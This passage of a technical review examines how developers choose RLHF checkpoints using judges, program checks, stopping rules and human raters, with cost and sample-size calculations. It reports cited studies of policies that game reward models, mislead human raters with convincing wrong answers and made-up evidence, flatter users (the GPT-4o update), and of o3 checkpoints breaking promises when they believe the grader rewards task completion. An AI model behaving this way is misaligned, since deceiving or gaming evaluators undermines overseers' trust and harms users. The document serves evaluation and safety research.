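Averaging helps even less with this problem when the ensemble is a panel of judges used only for selection. If each judge's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the training reward's errors, the panel's average score includes half of the exploited error, just as a single judge's score would. Averaging removes the judges' independent noise, so the panel will approve the same bad checkpoint more consistently. A panel adds protection only if the developer includes judges whose errors are less like the training reward's, or investigates the checkpoints on which the judges disagree.

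### Judges from other model families

A judge from a different model family is more likely to be independent, since its developer and training recipe are different. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a case where such judges did detect a decline. They trained a Qwen3.5 model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They then evaluated checkpoints on MindEval, a benchmark in which the model talks to a simulated patient and a judge rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

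The training reward kept rising, but MindEval scores rose and then fell. With GLM 5.2 as the judge, the score dropped from 3.69 at the best checkpoint to 3.37 at the last. The researchers had two other judges, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same conversations, and their scores fell by 0.31 and 0.54. By the end of training, about 60% of the policy's replies to held-out conversations began with "Okay", up from almost none.

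Besides their different origins, the judges had the advantage of reading whole ten-turn conversations. One of their five criteria covered repeated phrases and formulaic structure, and the score fell most on that criterion. The reward model scored one reply at a time, and a single "Okay" does no harm. A selector that uses different evidence can therefore catch errors that a second reward model of the same design would miss. No people rated these checkpoints, so all three judges could have made the same mistakes undetected.

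Models from different families share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which measures how far models' mistakes overlap after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The correction is needed because two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, even if they never make the same mistake.

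The study found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This extends earlier findings of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. The study also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them may match the errors of the strong model that supplied the training reward.

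Self-preference distorts the choice of checkpoint when training has made some candidates more like the judge than others. This can happen if the judge, or a related model, wrote or labelled the training data, which researchers call preference leakage. Later checkpoints then match the judge's preferences more closely, so their scores can rise without any real improvement. It is therefore not enough for the judge to come from a different model family than the policy. The judge should also be unrelated to the models that supplied the reward and the training examples.

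### The same instructions to a different judge

Scorers can also share an error because they follow the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. One language model, the verifier, supplied the reward by deciding which criteria each response met. They then checked the verifier's verdicts with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training.

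They ran the training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, they measured the share of criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The panel found a great deal of exploitation, but much less when the verifier was stronger.

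The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the other, but their mistakes fell into the same three categories in nearly the same proportions: accepting half of a two-part requirement, assuming that a response had said something it only implied, and accepting a loosely related point. A policy that learns to leave things implicit could therefore get false credit from both, although the similar proportions don't show that the verifiers erred on the same responses.

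The rubric caused a problem that changing the judge could not fix. Using the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the strong-verifier medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. A policy could therefore score higher with any judge that applied the rubric faithfully by adding material. The comparison included no human ratings, so it can't show which set of judgments was right. But a developer who had used the panel with the training rubric to choose between the two models would not have seen the disagreement. A separate selector needs its own description of a good response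 as well as its own model weights.

### Instructions that a program can check

A program can check some requirements without a judge, such as whether a response contains three commas or avoids a forbidden word. A confident tone or attractive formatting will not affect the result, and the program's errors should have almost no correlation with a reward model's errors in judging quality.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, show how much the choice between such tests and judges can matter. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from several sources, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which was then fourth on the RewardBench leaderboard. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, this reward model ranked existing language models best but trained one of the weakest policies.

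Another source was the researchers' own method, in which a larger Qwen model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each instruction. The same model then graded responses on every item, with help from programs where the requirement allowed it. The table gives results for the original model and for the policies trained with each kind of reward.

| Test | Original model | Skywork reward | Checklist reward |
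|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (win-rate, language-model judge) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (win-rate, language-model judge) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| InFoBench (share of requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| IFEval, loose (program checks) | 75.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| IFEval, strict (program checks) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |

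A developer who used AlpacaEval to choose between the trained policies would pick the Skywork policy, which leads by a wide margin on that benchmark. With FollowBench or IFEval, the developer would pick the checklist policy instead and might reject the Skywork policy as worse than the original.

On IFEval, the Skywork policy's strict score fell while its loose score rose slightly. Loose scoring removes things such as an opening line or formatting marks before checking each response. The gap between the two scores grew from 2.5 points to 7.8, which suggests that the policy had learned to wrap acceptable answers in extra text or formatting. That matters a lot if another program will read the output, but very little if a person will. IFEval scores also varied moderately between training runs, so small differences mean little.

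The disagreement also does not prove that the judges were wrong. The Skywork policy kept about half of its gain on AlpacaEval after adjustment for length, and its gain on Arena-Hard grew after adjustment for style. People might well have preferred its responses, but no one asked human raters. The study shows that training on a well-regarded reward model can move judge-scored and instruction-following results in opposite directions, so a developer who looks at only one kind of result will miss the conflict.

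Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the cause easier to see by adding a known error to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to maximize a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They also trained a policy without the bonus for comparison.

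On instruction-following data, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a strict instruction test, against 33.3 for the clean policy. But on Arena-Hard, where a separate language model judges the responses, it scored 10.5 against the clean policy's 8.5. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the self-praising policy. The researchers suspect that the exploit happened to match the judge's preferences, although a 2-point difference between single runs could also be chance.

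Arena-Hard did rank the clean policy higher when the researchers planted the same bias in training on medical questions, scoring it 10.6 and the self-praising policy 8.5. The clean policy also scored higher on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, in both this case and the earlier one. So a judge's correlation with an exploited error, measured on one kind of prompt, may not hold for another.

The main weakness of program checks is that they cover only a small part of what makes a response good. If a test registers a fraction *a* of any change in true quality, the threshold for ρ in the first example falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × *a*. A test that registers 20% of the change therefore needs ρ below 0.05. A program may well meet that condition, but the 0.5 drop in quality then appears as a drop of 0.1 at most, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The program will also miss a decline in anything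 it doesn't check, such as factual accuracy. Program checks are therefore better for rejecting checkpoints than for choosing one.

### Stopping on an independent score

A developer with a reasonably independent score can use it during training to stop the run when the score falls while the training reward still rises. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose a simple version for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. Their rule stops an RLHF job after two successive declines in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. Waiting for the second decline uses some extra computing time but doesn't reduce quality, because the earlier checkpoint is saved.

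They tested the rule on simulated jobs. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, following the pattern Gao and colleagues had found. In the other 40%, it kept improving. The table shows how well three rules identified the runs in which quality fell.

| Stopping rule | Stopped runs that were going bad | Bad runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
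|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive declines in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Always stop at 65% of the run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The comparison with training loss is instructive because loss levels off in both healthy and unhealthy runs. The 98.3% precision is less informative because Zhang and colleagues built the bad curves with the clear peak and fall that the rule detects. They acknowledge that they have not tried the rule on records of real training runs.

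The result also depends on how noisy the evaluation is. As the researchers raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.12, precision fell from 100% to 81%, and the share of bad runs that the rule caught fell from 100% to 70%. A real run may also level off instead of rising or falling. If six evaluations differ only by independent noise, there is about a 51% chance that they include two successive declines. Stopping on a true plateau does little harm, but the stop isn't proof of exploitation.

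More seriously, the simulation treats evaluation errors as independent noise, which amounts to setting ρ to zero. A judge that credits enough of the exploited error will give rising scores while quality falls, so the rule will never stop the run. In the example with the logarithmic curve, the scores from a judge with ρ = 0.25 would not start to fall until the policy had lost all its gains.

Mahmoud and colleagues tried a stopping signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled responses and measured how much less probable those responses became once they removed the rubric. The drop shrinks as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, this signal reached its best value within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so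 it gave no useful warning with the weak verifier.

The signal takes little compute and avoids a judge's errors in applying the rubric, but it still inherits the rubric's faults. With the strong verifier, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even in the medical run, where the panel preferred the original model to the final policy when judging without the rubric.

### Estimating the correlation

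A developer can estimate ρ from human ratings of a sample of responses, preferably from late checkpoints, where the exploited errors are most common. One method is to put all the scores on the same scale, subtract the human rating from both the training reward and the selector's score, and correlate the two differences. This overestimates ρ because a random mistake in the human rating enters both differences. If ρ is 0.2 and the human ratings are as noisy as the scorers, the estimate is 0.6.

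Two independent human ratings of each response, A and B, avoid the problem:

share of error credited = cov(reward − A, selector − B) / cov(reward − A, reward − B)

Here cov is the covariance. The numerator estimates the covariance of Z1 and Z2, and the denominator estimates the variance of Z1. Neither covariance uses the same rating twice, so the raters' random mistakes cancel out on average. The result equals ρ if the two scorers' errors have equal variance. Otherwise, it gives the share of exploited error that the selector credits. A bias common to both raters would still distort the result.

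This estimate describes a typical error, but training exploits particular ones. A selector may have a low average correlation with the training reward and still overrate long answers as the training reward does, which may be the one error that the policy exploits. The calculation is therefore worth repeating for whole checkpoints. If people find that quality fell by 0.5 between two checkpoints, while the training reward rose by 1.5 and the selector's score by 0.5, then the training reward overstated the change by 2.0 and the selector overstated it by 1.0, so the selector shared half of the exploited error. One pair of checkpoints gives only a rough figure, but it measures the error that training exploited.

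CAPA could help narrow the choice of judges before anyone collects human ratings, since it needs only the models' answers to test questions. It can't replace those ratings, because judges that make different mistakes on test questions could still rate the same styles of prose highly.

### When the selector becomes a target

A separate judge also becomes less independent of the models with repeated use. Suppose a developer picks the checkpoint that the judge scores highest out of ten, trains the next round from it, and repeats. If the checkpoints' true quality and the judge's bias each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner scores about 2.2 points above the average, half from quality and half from bias. Later rounds usually offer smaller improvements. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 and that of bias stays at 1, the winner scores about 1.7 points above the average,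 and 1.4 of those points come from bias.

Repeatedly choosing models by the judge's scores has the same effect as training the policy on those scores by gradient descent, but more slowly. A developer who uses the judge to choose learning rates, data mixtures or prompts causes this effect too. The exploited error then includes the judge's own error, so that part has a correlation of 1 with the judge's error. If the features that raise the judge's scores also make responses worse, further rounds of selection can lower true quality while the scores keep rising.

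Repairing the scorer helps only temporarily. Baldo and colleagues listed 20 behaviours that their reward model had encouraged, built about 15,000 new comparisons that marked responses with those behaviours as worse, and retrained the reward model. A new policy trained against it still improved on MindEval and then declined, mostly because of behaviours that were not on the list. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on test comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so this test did not reveal the new weaknesses. Viswanathan and colleagues found that checklists could be exploited too. In early experiments, their policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a general requirement to every checklist to stop this.

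A developer can slow this process by using one judge for routine choices and a second, with different instructions, for the few checkpoints that might be released. But if the second judge rejects a checkpoint and the developer tries again, that verdict also starts to guide the search.

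## What human raters catch and what they miss

Human ratings have so far been the standard for testing other selectors. But raters disagree with one another, overlook errors and sometimes like the same faults that training has exploited. Asking people to choose between checkpoints is a measurement with random errors and biases, just as scoring them with a reward model is.

### How often raters agree

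The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training comparisons agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those whose rankings were not used for training agreed 77.3% of the time. In AlpacaFarm, a single crowdworker matched the majority of three others 66% of the time.

The AlpacaFarm figure isn't directly comparable to InstructGPT's because it measures agreement with a majority, which is more reliable than one person. If each rater independently has probability p of picking the response that most people would prefer, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². InstructGPT's figures then imply a p of about 84% for the first group and 87% for the second. AlpacaFarm's 66% implies a p of about 74%, so two of its raters would agree only about 62% of the time.

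Rater errors shrink a policy's apparent lead just as a judge's errors do. If each vote is correct with probability p, the lead is multiplied by 2p − 1. A true win-rate of 55% would appear as about 53.4% with single votes from InstructGPT's first group of raters and 52.4% with single votes from AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers.

Raters disagree more when the responses are close in quality, and averaging over easy and hard pairs hides this. For Llama 2's human evaluations, Touvron and colleagues reported Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance, with partial credit for near misses on a rating scale. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when two models had similar win-rates. Checkpoints from one training run usually have similar win-rates, so raters will probably agree less on them than the published averages suggest.

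Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had ten engineering and computer science students judge whether a model's programs were correct. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the programs' correctness. The students were making some of the same mistakes, which adding more students of the same kind would not have removed.

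One shared tendency is to favour length. AlpacaFarm's annotators usually chose the longer response, although longer responses may often have been better. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were verbose, assertive or flattering. If a reward model learned these preferences from human comparisons, human raters will rate a policy more highly for exploiting them.

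### What reading a sample can find

In a spot-check, someone reads a small sample of a candidate model's responses. The reader can notice a problem without knowing in advance to look for it, whereas a score reflects only the qualities it was built to measure. Meta's developers noticed through a spot-check that Llama 2 had become worse at rhyming.

Readers can notice some faults only when they see many responses from the same checkpoint. About six in ten replies from the counselling policy that Baldo and colleagues trained began with "Okay". Raters can miss this pattern in an ordinary comparison task because each of them sees only a few responses from each policy, mixed with responses from others.

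A spot-check is likely to miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in a share p of responses, the chance that n independent responses contain none is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a rater finds no fault in 100 responses, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 responses without a fault, and even that rate would produce 1,000 faulty responses per million.

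The rule also implies that a small spot-check gives little evidence about which of two checkpoints is safer. If one has no faults in 100 responses and the other has two, chance could easily explain the difference.

The 3/n limit holds only if the reader recognises every fault. If the reader catches only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3/(nd), so a reader who misses half the faults can rule out only rates above 6% after 100 apparently clean responses. The sample must also resemble the responses users will receive, because a hundred clean answers to trivia questions are almost no evidence about the quality of a model's medical advice.

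### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF changes the share of errors that people catch. In the question-answering task, Llama-2-7B chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

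The researchers trained the policies with PPO, using three rewards. Two were reward models for question answering, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. The third, for programming, was whether a program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, which imitated the students' habit of checking programs with a few easy cases.

| Task and training reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
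|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so a developer choosing by human approval would have preferred a policy that was no better at the task. The last two columns cover only cases where both versions were wrong. In the first row, the share of errors that people caught fell from 59% to 35%. By the 3/(nd) formula, finding no errors in 100 responses would have ruled out error rates above about 5% before RLHF, but only those above about 9% afterwards.

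The students who evaluated the programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But its incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained policy's code was also harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. On the reading questions, the trained policy made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

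Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports two serious problems in the question-answering code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward models were never given the passages. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could favour arguments only for sounding right.

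Fluri and colleagues reran the experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the context missing from the original, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. The software had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

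Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that popular training software often truncates inputs. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters rarely have time to check a long source.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that a well-built RLHF pipeline teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the evidence about raters less, because they had the passage and still approved more wrong answers. A human check before release should expose a mistake like training with missing context, but here the ratings went up.

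### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Some faults in a model's advice appear only after the user has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping chatbot that had access to each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. They used DPO to train two versions of Llama-3-8B on preferences from a larger Llama model playing the customer. For one version, the simulated customer judged each conversation as soon as it ended, and for the other, it first learned whether the purchase met its requirements.

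The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the two chatbots. After deciding whether to buy, each person rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase was suitable and had the option to return it. After that, everyone gave a second rating.

| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
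| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, not buying scores 0 and an unsuitable purchase scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so the highest possible score is 1.

The first ratings differ by 0.05, well within their standard error of about 0.14. A developer who collected ratings at the end of the conversation would have judged the two chatbots equal, although one led customers to make decisions that were worse on average than buying nothing. More ratings of this kind would not have helped, because the first rating did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision among customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

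In simulated training runs, the immediate rating kept rising while the value to the customer fell. Choosing a checkpoint by that rating would therefore have favoured one of the most harmful checkpoints. Liang and colleagues explain that a rater who has to predict an outcome relies partly on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making the prediction too optimistic. Showing the rater an outcome that doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims removes this incentive.

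The experiment made deception unusually hard to detect because customers had no source of information besides the chatbot. The study shows that people can fail to notice when a chatbot misleads them, but not that human feedback would have taught it to mislead, since a language model supplied all the training preferences. Developers can reduce the problem by giving raters evidence they couldn't easily gather themselves, such as the results of extra tests on a program.

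### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a conflict between different kinds of human judgement when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review. The company ran the updated model on test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and ran separate safety tests. Internal experts spent time talking to it, which staff called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one in ordinary use. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side responses, and their patterns of use.

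Offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions, but chose to launch it, citing positive signals from users, and completed the release on 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

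The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

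This looks like circular selection, with people choosing the model. The A/B test counted the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the training reward included, so if users tend to approve of agreeable answers, both would have favoured a more agreeable model. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, and their impressions were less closely tied to the new reward.

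OpenAI published no figures from the expert tests and didn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Outsiders therefore can't tell how reliable such doubts are, or whether OpenAI should have given the experts more weight. But a vague objection from people who have used a model at length is a good reason to design a specific test before release, and a test for sycophancy would have been possible here.

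OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to spot-checks. It also committed to treating issues such as deception, hallucination and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results were good. For some updates, it planned an extra trial with users who volunteered to give feedback.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies have also used Chatbot Arena, the source of the human rankings in several of the studies above, to choose among models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) analysed data from about 2 million battles involving 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site and could then publish only the best one's score. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4.

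The best of 27 scores is likely to be inflated by luck (the winner's curse), and the two sides disagree about how much. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, rejects a claim that such testing can add 100 points or more. It says the figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose how widely the variants' scores varied. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

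LMArena's estimate is plausible if luck is the only source of the gain. The policies that Frick and colleagues put on the site had margins of error of about 10 points after 2,000 battles, which implies a standard error of about 4 points after 3,000. The best of 50 equally good variants would then score about 9 points above their average by luck. For a company to gain 100 points by picking the best of ten variants, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is far more than voting noise would produce, so most of that gain would reflect real differences in what voters like.

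Collecting new votes corrects for scores that were high by luck, but not for any bias that old and new voters share. If voters overrate some style, a company that selects models by their votes will also select for that style. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised to optimise for human preference, and it arranged to test the publicly available version as well (Willison, 2025).

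Singh and colleagues also looked at what a company could gain from the data it receives through such testing. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win-rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this doesn't show a similar gain with human voters, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge. The objection is fair, but the experiment does show how much a policy can gain from training on data that resembles the test.

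LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test several variants if the site has capacity, that larger laboratories submit more models, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Willison complained that LMArena's first public reply ignored the main issue, which was that a company could test dozens of variants and publish only the best score. LMArena has an interest in the outcome, and so do the researchers, many of whom worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

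Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting the number each company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena's policy, updated in September 2025, still allows multiple private variants. LMArena marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after release, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't prevent selective publication.

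The researchers had submitted the same model to LMArena twice, and it scored 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary statistical noise, because the margins of error were around 20 points or more. If so, a 15-point gap between two different checkpoints with similar numbers of votes would not show which one people prefer.

### Behaviour that depends on the grader

Human checks also assume that a checkpoint will behave in use as it does in a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this, based on checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities without any safety training.

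The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewarded completing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then attempted a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that would let it finish. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, over about 300 attempts in each case.

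| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The checkpoints rank in opposite orders in the two rows. The late checkpoint looks more trustworthy than the early one if the model has learned that the grader rewards honesty, but it breaks its promise more than twice as often as the early one if the model has learned that the grader rewards finished work. A developer who ran only a test that the model treated as a check on honesty would choose the late checkpoint.

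Neither more careful raters nor a judge in their place would solve this problem, because the responses in such a test really are honest. The 3/n rule also fails, because these responses are no longer a fair sample of the policy's behaviour elsewhere.

The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports. The researchers ran a broader set of experiments on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preference rather than that of users or company leaders increased during training. The increase was clear on some evaluations and small or uncertain on others.

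These were intermediate checkpoints, not the o3 that OpenAI released. As a side effect, fine-tuning on either set of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps because both sets mentioned honesty so much. The gap between the two conditions is therefore better evidence than either rate alone. The results don't show how often a finished chat model would behave this way, but they are a reason to be more suspicious of late checkpoints that do well only when they are obviously being tested.

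Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers would check for this with fewer resources. Højmark and colleagues avoided that method because a capable model may identify the statement as a test. In some of their examples, models did identify it as a test and sided with the user or the company because they predicted that answer would score well.

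## Sample sizes, prices and mixed designs

A developer who trusts a set of raters, human or simulated, must still decide how many comparisons to buy. Checkpoints often differ by only a few percentage points, and a small sample can't measure such a difference.

### How many comparisons a lead requires

Suppose people compare two policies and prefer the first one's response on a share 0.5 + δ of prompts. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of comparisons a test needs to tell this apart from an even split:

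n = (z_α + z_β)² / (4δ²)

The value of z_α is 1.96 for the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly finds a difference between equal policies one time in 20. The value of z_β is 0.84 if the test should detect a real lead 80% of the time (80% power) and 1.28 for 90%. Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many comparisons.

| True win-rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power | Comparisons to put the better policy ahead 95% of the time |
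|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 263 | 68 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,051 | 271 |
| 52.5% | 3,136 | 4,200 | 1,080 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 | 6,800 |

The last column uses an easier standard. A developer who has to release one of two checkpoints can take the one that wins more comparisons, without proving that they differ. This takes about a third as many comparisons as a test with 80% power. The stricter standard makes sense when the developer wants to claim an improvement, or when replacing the current model has drawbacks of its own.

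Close results are common even between unrelated models. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. Six pairs had a win-rate within 10 points of 50%. Their median distance from 50% was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect with 90% power. Lee concludes that an inconclusive human evaluation often reflects too small a sample rather than equally good models.

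The figures in the table are minimums because they count only decisive verdicts. If raters call 31.5% of comparisons a tie, as they did between Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, a developer needs about 1,145 comparisons to get 784 decisive ones.

The formula also assumes independent verdicts, but one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. Suppose 16 raters share the work equally, and the first policy's win-rate varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer then needs about 1,520 verdicts to match the precision of 784 independent ones. Hiring more raters reduces the problem, but collecting more verdicts from the same 16 soon stops helping. Lee found almost no such effect from repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena, but that finding doesn't cover a developer's own small team of raters.

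Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive verdicts and using its result to estimate the full sample size. In one of Lee's examples, a pilot of 50 gives a win-rate of 56%, which implies about 731 verdicts for 90% power. But with 50 verdicts the margin of error is about ±14 points, so the true win-rate could be 70%, which 66 verdicts would detect, or below 50%. A pilot this small can identify a large lead, but it is too imprecise to determine whether two similar checkpoints need 700 comparisons or 20,000.

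The number of comparisons needed also depends on whether people compare the two checkpoints directly or compare each with a reference model. Suppose one checkpoint beats the reference 55% of the time and the other 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first would beat the second 55% of the time, so 784 direct comparisons are enough. Comparing each checkpoint with the reference takes about 1,568 comparisons per checkpoint, four times as many in all, because the difference between the two win rates includes the noise in both.

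Using the same prompts for both checkpoints recovers some of this loss, because an unusual prompt then affects both scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends this paired analysis from two models to any number. For six open models and 1,497 shared exam questions, the analysis supported claims about which model was better only when it accounted for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

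Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. Dividing the 5% by 190 prevents this but raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55% win-rate from 784 per pair to about 2,000. Few developers need to rank every pair, so choosing the few pairs that matter in advance is cheaper.

### What a comparison costs

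In 2023, AlpacaFarm's human comparisons cost $300 per 1,000, 25 times the $12 price of its simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues paid their crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour, so if pay made up the whole price, each comparison took about 51 seconds. Rating one model on the 805 evaluation instructions cost $242 with people and about $10 in simulation. At those prices, the 784 comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate cost $235 with people and $9 in simulation. Detecting a 51% win rate takes 19,600 comparisons, which cost $5,880 with people and $235 in simulation.

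The ratio of human to simulated prices varied even then. *JudgeLM* (2023), which describes judges fine-tuned on GPT-4's verdicts, puts the cost of 100,000 such verdicts at about $4,000, or $40 per 1,000. AlpacaFarm's human price was 7.5 times that. AlpacaFarm's simulated verdicts cost less than JudgeLM's partly because AlpacaFarm used cheaper models alongside GPT-4 and put several comparisons into one request.

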